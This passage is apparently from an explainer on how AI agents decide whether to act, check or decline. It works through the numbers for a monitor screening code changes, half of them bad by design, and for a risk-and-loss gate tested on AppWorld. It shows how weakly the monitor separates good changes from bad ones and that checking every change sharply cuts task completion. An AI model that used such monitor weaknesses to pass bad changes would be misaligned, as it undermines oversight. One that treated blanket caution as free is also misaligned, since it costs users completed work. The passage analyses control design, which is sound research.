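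This was a reasonable response to weak evidence. Half of the changes were bad by design, so the system needed evidence to lower the risk from 50% to below 9.1%. That takes evidence more than ten times as likely for a good change as for a bad one. When Kudum and colleagues reduced the monitor's score to "warning" or "clear", it cleared 65% of the good changes and 45.5% of the bad ones, a ratio of only 1.4. A "clear" therefore lowered the risk only to about 41%.

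The same monitor could be useful if fewer changes were bad. If 10% were bad and its error rates stayed the same, a "clear" would lower the risk to about 7%, below the threshold, and a warning would raise it to about 15%, above it. But if only 5% were bad, the risk after a warning would still be under 8%, so the system should accept the change either way. By this calculation, the monitor can improve decisions at ten to one only when roughly 6% to 12.5% of changes are bad.

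*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that a check has value only if its result can change what the agent does. The paper also considers declining the action without checking it, an option the cost formula leaves out. As the possible loss grows, the best choice can move from acting to checking to declining.

At auto mode's error rates, if 2% of actions are wrong, about 0.35% of those that pass the check are still wrong, or one in 290. If a wrong action would be over 290 times as harmful as doing nothing, the agent should decline even after a pass, so there is no reason to run the check. A more reliable check would be worth running.

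Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle for agents that rely on stored facts, such as a customer's address from 60 days ago. The agent might use the address unchecked for printed documents but confirm it before shipping something valuable. When only the size of the possible loss changed, the gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium ones and 62.8% of high ones.

*POLAR* (2026) also separates the assessment of an action from the response to it. It first looks for a sequence of tool calls that could undo the proposed action. A separate policy then determines whether a poor result blocks the action, prompts the user for confirmation, or only adds a log entry. A developer can therefore change the response without changing the assessment.

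Choosing what to check doesn't remove the cost of caution. On AppWorld, with some of the agent's stored facts out of date, Wang and colleagues compared their gate with two simpler policies:

| | Runs with a harmful action | Tasks completed | Average checking cost per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never check | 19.5% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Check every change | 8.5% | 11.0% | 5.60 |
| Check according to risk and loss | 10.0% | 28.0% | 2.09 |

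The selective gate prevented nearly as much harm as checking every change, at less than half the checking cost. The agent also completed more than twice as many tasks, though still fewer than with no checks.
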